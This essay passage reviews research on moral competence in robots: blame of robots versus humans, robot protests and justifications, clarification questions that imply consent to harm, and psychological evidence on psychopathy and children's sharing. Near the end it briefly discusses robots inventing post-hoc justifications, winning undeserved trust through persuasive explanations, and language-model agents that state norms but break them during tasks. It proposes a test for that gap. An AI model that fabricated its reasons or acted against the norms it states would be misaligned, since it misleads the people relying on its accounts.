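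*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* reports another pattern from *AI in the Sky*, the study of lethal strikes. People blamed a human pilot far more for canceling a strike, which spared a child but risked a terrorist attack, than for launching it, but they blamed the artificial agents about equally for either choice. Findings from outside the group are mixed too. According to *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, some studies find that people judge artificial agents less harshly than humans, while others find as much blame or more, apparently depending on the context.

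Malle, Scheutz and five colleagues returned to the question in *People's Judgments of Humans and Robots in a Classic Moral Dilemma* (2025), which reports 13 studies with 7,670 participants, about 24 times as many as in 2015. Among other things, the researchers varied whether the one victim's death was a side effect of saving the others or the means of saving them, which information stood out, whether participants were Japanese or American, and whether participants were encouraged to feel empathy.

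Later evidence mostly did not support the main claim from 2015, because people's norms for humans and for robots turned out to be broadly similar. The only difference that remained was that people blamed a human less than a robot for refusing to sacrifice one person to save the others.

The theory of blame helps make sense of this. People can think the same action is right for a human and a robot and still blame the two differently, because blame also depends on reasons and excuses. Malle and his co-authors suggest that people make allowances for the human, whom they see as facing an impossible decision, but not for the robot. They call their evidence for this explanation mixed. People may make similar allowances for the pilot in the drone study, since they can excuse him for launching a strike by pointing to his orders, and they seem less ready to see a machine as part of a chain of command.

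The 2025 result is mostly good news for anyone who wants to copy human norms into robots. It found that people have broadly similar norms for humans and robots, so a survey of what nurses should do is a reasonable starting point for a robot nurse. If the norms were different, researchers would have to repeat their surveys about robots. However, the evidence comes from variants of one dilemma in which lives are at stake and both choices are terrible, so it doesn't show that people want robots to follow everyday norms such as standing in line.

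Copying how people assign blame would be riskier. A robot in the mine that learned from how people blame the repairman would learn that standing by is the more forgivable choice. If it then stood by, people would blame it more than they would blame him. To avoid that blame, its designers could make it more willing to sacrifice the one miner. But if people blame the robot more only because they don't see that its decision was just as hard, their blame is a poor reason to change whom it lets die.

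## Why does talking about norms count as part of competence?

If people blame the robot in the mine more than the repairman because they don't see that its decision was just as hard, the robot could tell them so. Malle's group counts this kind of talk as part of competence, together with criticism of other people's violations. The group's argument, spread over several papers, has four steps:

1. The main function of morality is to regulate people's behavior.
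2. A judgment that stays in somebody's head regulates nobody else.
3. Regulation therefore requires people to criticize violations, and to explain, justify or excuse their own.
4. So an agent that can't do these things lacks part of moral competence.

In *A Social-Conceptual Map of Moral Criticism*, Voiklis, Cusimano and Malle (2014) argue for the first two steps. Moral psychologists mostly study judgment, reasoning and emotion, which all happen inside the person judging, and it would be puzzling if morality regulated behavior through these alone. In *Moral Cognition and its Basis in Social Cognition and Social Regulation*, Voiklis and Malle trace the need for regulation to selfish goals, which persist even in societies with many rules and obligations.

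Jackson and Williams, two computer scientists at the Colorado School of Mines, reach the fourth step in a different way. In *On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots*, they argue that people naturally perceive a robot that speaks as a social and moral agent. What the robot says can then affect the norms of the people around it, so it needs competence in moral communication as well as in moral decisions.

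The first step is reasonable as a claim about communities, since somebody has to teach and enforce a library's rules. The second is too strong, because regulation requires some outward sign of the judgment, but not necessarily speech. A woman who privately decides that her neighbor is dishonest may stop lending him tools, and he may notice and change his ways. Voiklis and colleagues themselves ask whether gestures and facial expressions might convey the same kinds of criticism as words. The advantage of words is that she can use them to tell her neighbor which norm he broke.

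Voicing a moral judgment may also improve it. Criticism burdens the offender, so the critic must be able to justify it. According to Voiklis and Malle, moral judgments guide how people regulate behavior, and this regulation in turn constrains the judgments to be fair and based on evidence. A robot that had to defend its criticism would need to keep track of its evidence.

### The silent robot

The fourth step is the most doubtful. A community needs some members to object when others break its norms, but not every member has to. A shy reader who has never hushed anybody can be competent with a library's norms, because the staff and other readers do the hushing. A robot that always whispers, never eats near the shelves and never comments on anyone else's behavior could likewise be a model visitor.

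Malle and Scheutz can accept much of this, because they allow for partial competence. They could also reply that a competence is a disposition. The shy reader could explain why she had taken her phone outside if somebody asked her, but the silent robot could not. The difference matters when two norms conflict, because every option then breaks one of them. Even if the silent robot chooses well, it will sometimes look like an ordinary rule-breaker and be unable to correct that impression.

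The argument therefore supports a robot's ability to account for its own actions more strongly than its ability to criticize others. People can go on regulating each other even if a robot never criticizes anybody. But if the robot can't give its reasons, somebody else has to reconstruct them, and a patient with a grievance can't do that.

### Words for norms, violations and responses

Both abilities require a vocabulary. Malle and Scheutz sort moral words into three domains, each with two subdivisions. The examples in this table are only illustrations:

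| Domain | Subdivisions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Norms | Qualities of agents; the norms themselves | "honest", "fair"; "forbidden", "duty" |
| Violations | The violation; the violator | "theft", "lie"; "thief", "culprit" |
| Responses | By other people; by the violator | "blame", "forgive"; "apologize", "regret" |

A robot with only the first domain could state a rule but not report that anyone had broken it. With the first two, it could report a theft but not understand the thief's apology. Malle and Scheutz describe this scheme as an early design step, a structured set of keywords that would help a program categorize and connect large numbers of words in text. Sorting words is much easier than using them. For example, a program can file "negligent" under violators without being able to tell a negligent nurse from an unlucky one. Telling them apart takes the kind of judgment that blame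 requires.

### How people understand 28 verbs of criticism

Voiklis and colleagues studied one part of the third domain, the verbs for criticizing somebody. They took 40 verbs from Roget's Thesaurus, starting from synonyms of "blame", and used dictionaries and a collection of more than 425 million words of American English to remove the rare and ambiguous ones. This left 28 verbs, such as "scold", "rebuke" and "denounce". (The printed list has only 27.)

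They put each verb into the same sentence, such as "He scolded her for the bad thing she had done". Then they asked 300 fluent English speakers, recruited on Mechanical Turk, to rate the sentences on seven-point scales. The participants formed ten groups of 30, and each group answered just one question about all the verbs. The questions were:

- whether the criticism was more like a private thought or a public action
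- whether he addressed her or told other people
- how likely the two were to talk about it afterwards
- how likely she was to improve
- how bad her offense was
- how thoughtful he was
- how intense his emotion was
- how socially acceptable his criticism was
- how similar it was to blaming her
- how similar it was to punishing her

A different group of people answered each question, so any link between two features had to come from how the groups understood the verbs, rather than from an individual's theory that, say, angry criticism is thoughtless.

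The groups' average ratings were reliable. Cronbach's α, a measure of this reliability with a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.71 for the likelihood of improvement to 0.97 for social acceptability. But α rises with the number of raters N, so it makes individuals look more unanimous than they are. The average correlation r between two raters follows from it:

r = α / (N − (N − 1)α)

With 30 raters, an α of 0.97 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52 between two raters, and an α of 0.71 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.08. A robot could therefore predict fairly well how a group would take the word "berate", but less well how a particular patient would.

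A principal components analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that account for many ratings, produced two main ones. The first is intensity. Intense criticism implied a severe offense and strong emotion, while mild criticism seemed more acceptable and more likely to lead to a conversation. The second dimension is how far the critic engages with the offender, from private disapproval or talk with others to a public act directed at her. Typical verbs fall into four clusters:

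| | To the offender's face | In the offender's absence |
|---|---|---|
| Intense | attack, lash out, berate | revile, vilify, slander |
| Mild | accuse, criticize, blame | disapprove, find fault, object to |

The fourfold scheme leaves out a large group of verbs near the center of the map. Voiklis and colleagues thought that further features, such as context, role or relationship, might separate them.

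The likelihood that the offender would improve formed a third component almost by itself, separate from the two main dimensions. People also agreed less about it than about any other feature. This is a problem for the regulation argument, because criticism is supposed to lead to improvement. Voiklis and colleagues suggest, quite plausibly, that people can't judge this likelihood without knowing the offender or the offense. Still, the study shows how people understand different kinds of criticism, not which kinds work. A robot could use the map to choose a verb that people would find acceptable, but not to predict whether a mild remark or a sharp one was more likely to stop a visitor from shouting.

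The study tested only English, and in every sentence a man criticized a woman. The researchers expected speakers of any language to be able to rate its verbs in this way, but this has to be checked in each language. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, found parallel patterns of blame in Japan and the United States, but people who assign blame in similar ways may still divide up their words for criticism differently. In a language such as Japanese, where the choice of verb forms often depends on the speakers' relative status, status could well matter more than in English.

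### Reasons and causes

An agent that faces criticism can try to justify or excuse what it did, and which of these makes sense depends on whether it acted intentionally. Malle and Scheutz use the example of Sharon, who took a T-shirt out of a store without paying. With no further information, about 75 percent of people judge that she did so intentionally. If she was homeless and needed a shirt, that need is a reason, which implies that she chose to take it. If she forgot to take the shirt off before leaving the fitting room, her forgetting is a cause, which implies that she took it unintentionally.

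An agent that violates a norm intentionally has considered something and decided, so a reason can justify the violation, and critics want to know whether that reason was good enough. An unintentional violation has no such reason. If the forgetful Sharon said she needed a shirt, she would be confessing to theft. She has to point to a cause she didn't choose, and even then people will ask what she could and should have done differently. Forgetting is only a partial excuse, since she could have checked what she was wearing.

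Some reasons explain a violation without justifying it. In another of their examples, Paul loses his job, walks into the personnel manager's office and shoots her. Losing the job explains why he did it, but hardly anyone would accept it as a justification. People might consider the shooting justified if the manager had been holding two hostages.

To give such accounts, a robot must first determine which of its actions were intentional. Malle and Scheutz propose that it compare what happened with what it planned. If a robot nurse wakes a patient to give him his medication, as planned, it should cite the norm that he must have the drug on time. If it wakes him by accidentally dropping a tray, it should cite the cause, perhaps a wet floor, and work out whether it could have taken another route. Malle and Scheutz expect simulating such alternatives to be extremely challenging unless designers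 limit the causes and norms the robot has to consider.

Their test doesn't work well for side effects. They treat collateral damage as the main example of unintentional behavior that deviates from a plan, which fits harm the robot failed to predict. But suppose the robot nurse predicts that it will knock over one patient's water on its way to another who has stopped breathing, and goes anyway. The spill doesn't deviate from the plan, even though the robot wasn't trying to cause it. The robot owes the first patient a reason, and blaming the wet floor would be misleading.

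A robot's account of its choice also has to be true. A robot with good language software could make up a better reason afterward than the one that led to its choice, and listeners would have trouble telling the difference. A robot that has learned only which actions bring rewards has no norm to cite, so any justification it gave would be made up.

### Robots that object and robots that justify

Robots can also speak up before a violation. In Briggs and Scheutz's 2014 experiment, a humanoid robot tried to dissuade people from a task by refusing verbally and acting distressed, and this significantly affected whether they completed it.

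That result doesn't show whether people respond to the robot's looks, its voice or what it says. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014) had participants work with a robot, either a small humanoid or a non-humanoid one, that protested aloud against a command. In their initial results, a humanlike appearance did not significantly change what people did or how much agency they saw in the robot. Appearance may still have a modest effect, which a small experiment can easily miss.

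In *When Robots Object*, Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz then examined the role of the voice, since people might have been responding to the sound of speech rather than to the objection and its justification. They found evidence for the usefulness of what their subtitle calls "verbal, but not necessarily spoken protest".

These experiments support the idea that a robot's words can regulate people's behavior. They are weaker evidence that norms are the reason, because a person may stop giving an order just to spare a robot that seems upset. Separating these explanations would require comparing how people respond when a robot protests a wrongful command and when it protests a harmless one just as strongly.

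*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments, with a total of 3,596 participants, on robots that must break one norm to keep another. A justification gives the reason the robot acted, as a mere explanation does, but also identifies the norms and values the action upheld. Justifications did more than explanations to reduce disapproval and restore the robot's perceived trustworthiness, even when participants disagreed with what the robot had done.

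According to the paper, people blame the robot for the particular violation but still credit it with a general ability to make trustworthy decisions. This is probably the best evidence that communicating about norms contributes something of its own, since naming the norm had an effect beyond that of giving a reason. But the experiments measured how trustworthy the robot seemed. A robot that chose badly and justified itself well might gain trust in the same way, and people would then rely on it when they shouldn't.

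### When a question implies consent

A robot can know the right norm, intend to follow it and still say the wrong thing. In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, Jackson and Williams (2019) imagine someone telling a robot to punch Sean. The robot knows two people called Sean, so it asks which one, and its question implies that it is willing to punch at least one of them. Later refusing to punch the Sean whom the speaker names doesn't take back that implication.

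Jackson and Williams trace the problem to the fact that robots typically ask for clarification as soon as they detect an ambiguity, before any moral reasoning about the command. This was true even of DIARC, the Tufts architecture, which was the only one they knew of that could both ask for clarification and reason morally about commands.

The researchers tested the effect with videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 meters tall, in a laboratory with two computers. They recruited 60 Americans on Mechanical Turk and kept 58, 29 in each of two conditions. Everyone first watched a harmless conversation about an experiment running on one of the computers. They then rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, and how permissible the robot would think it was, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible). In a second video, a man asked the robot either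 to inspect "the computer" or to knock it over, and in both cases the robot asked whether he meant the one on the left or the one on the right. Participants then answered the same two questions.

| Question | Difference in change between conditions | 95% credible interval | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the robot think it permissible? | 1.04 standard deviations | 0.45 to 1.61 | 331 |
| Is it permissible? | 1.03 standard deviations | 0.49 to 1.60 | 310 |

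Both ratings rose by about one standard deviation more after the request to knock over a computer than after the request to inspect one, which is a large effect. The Bayes factors mean that the data were more than 300 times as likely if the conditions differed as if they did not. Earlier experiments in which people only read such dialogues had similar results.

The first result is easy to accept, since asking which computer to knock over does suggest that the robot is willing to do it. The second needs more caution because, as Jackson and Williams acknowledge, the man's request may have changed people's minds, rather than the robot's question. The robot asked a question in both conditions, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. Separating them would have required a third group, in which the man asked the robot to knock over a computer and the robot refused or did nothing.

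It is also unclear whether any norm became weaker. Someone who hears a man in a laboratory calmly ask a robot to knock over a computer may conclude that the computer is worthless but believe as firmly as before that people must not destroy valuable equipment. Jackson and Williams mention this possibility among the inferences future work should examine. A follow-up, *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020), repeats that such clarification requests weaken people's perception or application of norms, but limits the claim to the experimental contexts studied so far.

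Jackson and Williams planned to try having the robot ask questions that draw attention to the norm ("Do you really want me to knock over a computer?"), refuse, or rebuke the person outright. They noted that a refusal also has to be neither too general nor too specific. "I cannot damage laboratory equipment" sounds more natural than a refusal to damage "things" or one that mentions only the two computers in question.

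### When a robot should hold back

People may not want robots to rebuke them. Malle and Scheutz expect people to see robots as low in status, and those with low status aren't always free to criticize others. They conclude that a robot will sometimes have to hold back its criticism, unless a concern such as safety overrides the norms of blaming.

A robot that reported an offender to somebody else would be criticizing them in their absence, which they might resent more than criticism to their face. The robot could often avoid this by speaking to the offender first, as the patrol robot does when it quietly warns a police officer. Mild criticism should also help, since people found it more acceptable, but a robot that was equally mild about every offense would seem not to care about the serious ones.

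Sometimes a private word isn't enough. If a nurse has already given a patient the wrong dose, the doctor needs to know, whatever the staff then think of the robot. Malle and Scheutz suggest that robots in rescue, military and police teams may first have to earn enough trust to be allowed to monitor and enforce norms. Ward staff would probably grant that trust more readily if they knew from the start which mistakes the robot would report, and to whom.

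## Are the components separate capacities in the human mind?

In 2015, Malle and Scheutz called an agent partially competent if, for instance, it can judge but not decide, or can judge and decide but not communicate. A robot that whispers in the library but can't say why would fit this description, because it has some of the components and lacks another. The two works Malle and Scheutz cite for this idea are both about machines, but they add that at least some of the capacities come in degrees in children and in patients with certain clinical deficits.

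The list of components could simply sort what people expect of one another, much as a driving examiner sorts driving into steering, observation and parking. A learner can fail on parking alone, but that doesn't show that the brain has a separate part for it. Alternatively, the list could describe separate mechanisms in the mind, in which case an injury or an unusual childhood might remove one and leave the rest intact.

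The group's texts mostly support the first reading. Malle and Scheutz say they are listing what ordinary people expect, and Malle had earlier called it a grave mistake to look for a single moral module. They also write that moral decision making is no different from any other, except that norms guide and constrain the choice. If so, the action component isn't a mechanism of its own. But in the same paper they lean toward the second reading when they call the elements "distinct but related" and describe young children and autistic people as able to detect violations but less able to act on norms. The 2019 requirements analyze how the mind holds norms, without claiming that learning, reasoning and action are separate capacities.

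A designer can use the list whether or not the components are separate capacities in the human mind. If they are, the designer has an extra reason to build and test them one at a time, because the human mind would already be an example of how they can work separately.

### What a dissociation would prove

Psychologists test whether two capacities have separate mechanisms by looking for dissociations, cases where one capacity works and the other does not. A group of people who judge well but act badly would be a one-way dissociation between judging and acting. It would show that good judgment doesn't require good action, but not that the two have different mechanisms.

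Suppose that judging and acting depend on a single ability, and that judging takes at least 3 units of it and acting at least 5. Somebody with 4 units will judge well but act badly because acting is harder, even though both use the same ability.

If judging and acting relied on a single ability, and acting only required more of it, no one could act well and judge badly. If researchers found people who did, as well as people who judge well and act badly, they would have a two-way dissociation that this explanation could not account for. Even then, the two capacities might share one store of norms. People might use one route to it for judging and another for acting, so that damage to either route would impair one capacity and spare the other.

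The framework's definitions make some two-way dissociations impossible. A library visitor who keeps quiet without knowing the norm isn't complying with it, so nobody can have norm-guided action without norm representation, however the brain works. Malle and Scheutz drew their elements as a stack with prerequisites at the bottom, and in both of their examples of partial competence, a lower element is present and a higher one is missing. For much of the list, therefore, human evidence could show at most a one-way dissociation, which is the weaker kind.

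### Offenders who know the rules

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes dishonesty, poor impulse control, and a lack of empathy and guilt. People with psychopathy seem like good candidates for knowing norms without following them. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) compared 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders from a Dutch forensic psychiatric center with 35 healthy men.

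Psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy men read 21 dilemmas and said whether they would take the action described in each. In 14 of them the harm was "personal", such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. In the other seven it was "impersonal", such as flipping a switch. All three groups said yes more often to the impersonal harms, and the groups did not differ reliably overall (F(2, 69) = 0.21, p = 0.81). The men also answered direct questions about how important it is to keep a promise or not to steal. On these questions the psychopathic offenders scored 276 on average, the other offenders 290 and the healthy men 286, and these differences were not reliable either.

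The psychopathic offenders did differ in their response to stress. Their levels of the hormone cortisol did not rise significantly during a stressful test, but those of both other groups did. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths understand right and wrong without normal emotional responses, but don't care about what they know. In the framework's terms, they would have the norm and judgment components but lack the action component.

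The study is too small to show that the groups judge alike. With 14 people in one group and 35 in the other, a standard test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is very large, about 0.9 standard deviations or more. In 11 of the personal dilemmas, the harm would benefit other people. The psychopathic offenders had the highest rate of yes answers in eight of these, and in four the gap was 20 to 40 percentage points. Cima and colleagues report that these differences were not significant, but a study with so few men could miss real differences.

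Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (2016). Psychopathy correlated 0.16 with unusual choices in sacrificial dilemmas and 0.10 with unusual moral reasoning, small effects that account for less than 3 percent and about 1 percent of the variation. A correlation of 0.16 corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.3 standard deviations between two equal groups, and a study would need about 150 people in each group to have a good chance of finding it. Cima and colleagues could therefore easily have missed a real difference, though probably not a big one. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) had also noted that direct tests of explicit moral judgment showed no consistent deficits in psychopaths.

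It is less clear that these tests measure knowledge of norms. Marshall and colleagues counted it as unusual to accept harming one person to save several, but by some definitions that is the more rational answer. Communities also have no settled rule for footbridge and trolley dilemmas, so these dilemmas test how people weigh norms against consequences more than which norms they know. The questions about promises and stealing come closer to measuring knowledge of norms, as do tasks in which people sort words such as "theft" and "charity" into right and wrong. Psychopathic people very often do these sorting tasks as well as anyone, according to the Psychonomic Society's *We need to talk about Kevin (and psychopathy)*.

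"Would you?" is also a different question from "Is it right?" *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports in its title that psychopathic traits affect answers to the first question but not the second. If that is right, a difference was more likely to appear on "Would you?", the question Cima and colleagues asked, which makes their null result slightly more impressive. It also means that they tested judgment less directly than their title suggests.

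### What the same answer can hide

Two people can give the same answer to a dilemma for different reasons. Researchers have tried to separate the reasons with the CNI model, which estimates a person's sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and general preference for inaction (I). In a traditional dilemma, where a norm forbids an act that would do more good than harm, the chance that somebody accepts the act is

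P(yes) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

The CNI model estimates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and general preference for inaction (I). In dilemmas where a norm forbids an act that does more good than harm, a hypothetical person with C = 0.3, N = 0.5 and I = 0.5 would accept the act 47.5 percent of the time. So would someone with C = 0, N = 0.05 and I = 0.5, who hardly responds to norms at all. Counting only yes answers to these dilemmas would miss the difference, so the model also uses dilemmas in which a norm requires the act, or in which the act does more harm than good. *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment* applied the model in a preregistered study of 443 people.

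The choice of method has affected what researchers conclude. Larsen and colleagues claimed in a 2020 review that there was no consistent, well-replicated evidence of deficits in moral judgment in psychopathy. In a reply on the blog Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care, other researchers object that the only dilemmas the review analyzed were traditional ones. Using the CNI model, they found substantial deviations in people with elevated psychopathic traits, especially in how far their answers conform to moral norms.

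A lower N could still mean either that a person doesn't know what others consider wrong or that the person doesn't share the standard. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an experiment on American online workers that tried to separate these two explanations. Some participants said whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others said whether society would. If psychopathic traits mattered only because people with them understood society's views differently, the traits should have been equally related to both kinds of answer. The results suggest that both a different understanding of society's views and different personal standards play a role.

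This is close to the distinction the 2019 definition requires, because representing a norm means knowing what the community follows and demands, whatever one thinks of it. If people high in psychopathy partly misjudge what society accepts, their norm representations aren't fully intact, and the claim that they "know but don't care" is too simple. But the participants were online workers with varying levels of psychopathic traits, so the finding may not apply to convicted offenders.

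Older research also points to a difference in representation. According to Cima and colleagues, adult psychopaths typically judge it just as forbidden to wear pajamas to a restaurant as to hit a waiter there. Such a person knows both norms but not how much stronger one is, and the framework counts a norm's strength as part of its representation. Cima and colleagues object that the scenarios were designed for children. They add that juvenile psychopaths seem to make the opposite error and judge most things permissible, and a lack of emotion doesn't obviously explain why the error would reverse with age.

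In the second group of offenders in the 2010 study, who were not psychopathic, about 35 percent had committed murder and 48 percent a sexual offense, compared with 29 and 36 percent of the psychopathic group. They too gave ordinary answers about right and wrong. The gap between judgment and conduct is therefore not special to psychopathy. Someone who parks in a space for disabled drivers, knowing it is wrong, shows a mild form of it. If such gaps were enough to prove that judgment and action are separate mechanisms, everyday examples would have settled the question without a study.

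### Four stickers

Malle and Scheutz give another example, writing that young children can detect a number of violations but often have difficulty integrating norms into their own planning. Smith, Blake and Harris (2013) studied such a gap at the Boston Museum of Science in *I Should but I Won't*. Their first study included 102 children aged three to eight.

Each child got four scented stickers. In one group, the children could keep them all or put any number in an envelope for a child who would visit later. Afterward, they said how many another child should share. In the other group, the children said how many they should share, and then guessed how many another child had left for them. In a second study, 59 other children predicted how many they would share if they had the chance.

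| Average number of stickers, out of four | Ages 3–4 | Ages 5–6 | Ages 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children actually shared | 0.50 | 1.15 | 1.71 |
| Children predicted they would share | 0.94 | 1.37 | 2.09 |
| Children said they should share | 1.76 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Children said another child should share | 2.40 | 2.35 | 1.90 |
| Children guessed another child had shared | 2.82 | 2.20 | 2.25 |

Even the youngest children said they ought to share about half their stickers, but they gave away only half a sticker on average. They didn't think the norm exempted them, and they expected other children to be generous. Weak self-control didn't explain the gap either. Older children did better at a game in which they had to say "night" when shown a picture of the sun, but once Smith and colleagues took age into account, scores on the game no longer predicted sharing.

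Children under seven predicted that they would keep most of the stickers, whereas a child who meant to share and gave in at the last moment should have predicted an equal split. This doesn't fit Malle and Scheutz's description very well, because the children were able to plan, and they knew the norm but expected not to follow it. Smith and colleagues suggest that when following the norm means giving something up, children weigh it more heavily as they get older.

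The framework has no component for that weight. It represents a norm's strength as how strongly the community demands that people follow it, and a child can know this well and still discount it. The offenders raise the same difficulty if Cima and colleagues are right about them. Both groups seem to have every capacity on the list but to be unwilling to use one of them. Malle and Scheutz define a competence as a capacity, so a four-year-old who could share but won't is arguably as competent as one who does.

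The study has a few limitations. Only eleven of the youngest children had the chance to share, and a different group of children said what they themselves should do. But the gap also appears in individuals within the sharing group, where 70 percent of the youngest gave less than they said another child should give, compared with 24 percent of the oldest. The experimenter had also told the children that the stickers were theirs and they could keep them all, which sounds like permission. And if few preschoolers share equally, it is doubtful that equal sharing is a norm of their own community, and they may have been reporting an adult norm.

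### Autism

Malle and Scheutz also write that people on the autism spectrum can detect violations, although their everyday behavior "often breaks through norms and conventions". They cite two 2011 studies of moral judgment by Zalla and colleagues for the first claim but nothing for the second, so they are comparing a laboratory result with a general impression.

The comparison would be difficult even with good data on conduct. A short story in an experiment usually contains everything the reader needs to judge it, whereas people in a crowded room have to notice which norm applies while they follow a conversation and prepare a reply. A person might judge the stories well and find the crowded room exhausting even though no separate mechanism is failing, as in the example with a single ability.

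An apparent norm violation can also have several causes. An autistic visitor who leaves a reading room without saying goodbye may have had a competing need, such as getting away from painful lights. They may never have learned the norm because nobody stated it. Or their friends may not expect a goodbye, so they may be following the norms of a different community. Only a person who knew the norm, wanted to follow it and couldn't work it into their plans would fit Malle and Scheutz's description. Autistic people also differ greatly from one another, so a statement about what they "often" do is a poor guide to any individual.

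A two-way dissociation would also require people who reliably act on norms but can't judge whether others have broken them, and none of these groups fits that description. The patients with damage behind the forehead don't, because most of their moral judgments were normal. Cima and colleagues also point out that such patients resemble psychopaths in their lack of inhibition, so they aren't a good example of people who follow norms either.

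### One calculation for judging and acting

A single system that assigns values to actions could produce the children's gap without any division between judgment and action. Suppose that a child who gives away *k* of four stickers values the result as

V(k) = s(4 − k) − w|2 − k|

Here *s* is how much the child likes each sticker, and *w* is how much it bothers the child to be one sticker away from an equal split. The formula and the numbers are invented. A four-year-old with s = 3 and w = 1 gets 10 from keeping everything and 6 from sharing equally, so she keeps everything. An eight-year-old with s = 3 and w = 4 gets 4 from keeping everything and 6 from sharing equally, so he shares.

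If the four-year-old is asked what she *should* do and ignores her own wish for stickers, *s* drops to zero and an equal split comes out best. If she is asked what she *will* do, she puts *s* back and correctly predicts that she will keep the stickers. The same calculation therefore yields the norm, the behavior and the prediction, and only *w* has to change with age.

Smith and colleagues mention a cross-cultural study that fits this well. In most cultures, children as young as three split things equally between two dolls but kept more when they stood to gain. However, sharing also increases with age when children give up nothing by it, which fits less well because the formula predicts that children of every age will share equally in that case. So something besides the balance between norm and desire must also develop.

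The formula was made to fit known results, which is easy to do. It shows that a single mechanism could produce the gap, but not that there is only one. Value-based accounts of compliance in neuroscience make a similar proposal about the brain, and Malle and Scheutz's remark that moral decisions are like other decisions would be consistent with that proposal.

### Learning without a store

Learning and representation are even harder to separate. Learning a norm means coming to represent it, so nobody could be good at learning norms without being able to represent them. But someone could represent old norms without being able to learn new ones. A person with severe amnesia, for example, might keep lifelong table manners but forget a rule they heard that morning. This would be another one-way dissociation, showing that keeping old norms doesn't depend on acquiring new ones.

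In the algorithm by Sarathy and colleagues, the interval that represents a norm is the result of updating on the evidence so far. One can describe the updating and the interval separately, but without the updating, every norm would have the interval [0, 1]. A human memory that changes a little with each experience might work the same way, with no point at which learning ends and storage begins.

A more radical possibility is that people don't store norms as separate items. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) belongs to a line of thought in which people act appropriately by completing patterns they have learned. A woman who enters a library lowers her voice because, in her experience of libraries and of people like herself, that is what usually comes next. If somebody asks why she is whispering, she says "because it's a library" because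 that answer usually follows the question. Representation, learning, reasoning, action and communication would then be five uses of one ability to predict.

This account explains some results at least as well as a store of norms does, including how quickly people recognized that reading is allowed in a library. It has more trouble explaining the difference between common and required behavior. The learned patterns would have to include what happens after someone does something unusual, such as people hissing at a loud call but not reacting to a black coffee.

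A mind that contains all these learned patterns arguably does represent norms. In 2019, Malle and colleagues wrote that a person who complies with norms must have something in mind that lets their action conform, and that this something "may be called a norm representation". Learned patterns would meet that broad standard. Malle and colleagues apply a narrower one when they deny norm representations to reward learners, which can't state a norm or recognize a conflict between two. A pattern completer that could do both would meet the narrower standard too, and the dispute would then be about the format in which people store norms, not whether they have them.

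Changing a single rule could help test whether people keep one record of a norm and use it for everything or rely on several learned patterns. Suppose a library sign announces that talking is allowed this afternoon. If people use one record, then once they have understood the sign, they should stop whispering, stop blaming talkers and be able to explain the change, all at about the same time. If they rely on several patterns, they might keep whispering for a while after their opinions have changed. Many people would probably whisper for the first few minutes, but that wouldn't settle the matter, because a person with a single record could also have a habit of whispering that takes time to fade.

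### What machines can and can't settle

The 2019 claim that machines could not recognize the relations that define a context is no longer true without qualification. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, can identify from a photograph that a nurse is handing medicine to a patient. But the 2019 paper also raised the harder problem that some relations become clear only over seconds and others over hours. A photograph of a visitor at a hospital bedside doesn't show whether he has just arrived or should have left an hour ago. A good description of a photograph therefore doesn't show that a robot could keep track of its context through a shift on a ward.

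Recognizing the context is also only the first step. Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, still held that artificial agents "fundamentally lack social and moral competence". One of his examples is Google Assistant, which has no norm against announcing the weather while its owner is asleep. He also mentions robots that deliver medication or survey a battlefield. These examples support his claim about devices that follow commands, but they are weaker evidence about language models, which can usually give a good answer when asked what one should not do while somebody is asleep.

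Olson's own system is divided differently from the five components. One part infers which norms a speaker believes from their statements and resolves conflicts between those statements. Another combines many speakers' statements to infer what a population believes. A third uses its own moral principles to select which of those norms the system should adopt. Olson tested the system with 34 questions about moral norms and 75 about conventional ones, in a "normal" world and an "inverted" one, where its teachers presumably endorse the reverse of the usual norms.

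Olson's machine can record that everyone around it approves of something and still decline to do it. A machine that went straight from learning a norm to acting on it would be corrupted in the inverted world. The experiment with online workers looked for the same separation between knowing a norm and adopting it in people, by asking some of them about society's standards and others about their own. None of the five components covers adoption, since an agent can represent, learn, reason with and discuss a norm without intending to adopt it. People who know a norm and break it may not have adopted it, and the behavior of the children with the stickers suggests that adoption comes in degrees.

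A language model that can act, for example by sending messages or running programs, could also say one thing about norms and do another. Its answers to questions about norms show what it can represent and communicate, but not what it will do when a task gives it a reason to break one. Researchers could test this fairly by borrowing the design of the sticker study. They would first give the model a task in which breaking a norm helps it finish, and only afterward ask it what an agent in its position should do. They would also ask separate copies of the model to predict what they would do in the same task. If the copies correctly predicted the violation, the problem would be that the model gives the norm too little weight. If they predicted compliance, the model might have been too busy with the task to notice that the norm applied.

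*NormGym*, the 2026 test that puts a newcomer in a community with a hidden norm, comes closer to measuring conduct than a questionnaire does. But a newcomer may do badly because it failed to learn the norm or because it learned the norm but didn't apply it. Asking it afterward to state the norm would help distinguish these two causes.

Such results could show whether the division into components is necessary. If one trained network learned a community's norms, resolved conflicts between them, followed them and explained them truthfully, engineers wouldn't have to build five separate parts to achieve competence. But separate parts might still have formed inside the network during training. To find out, engineers would have to disable pieces of it and see whether, say, its explanations failed while its conduct stayed the same.

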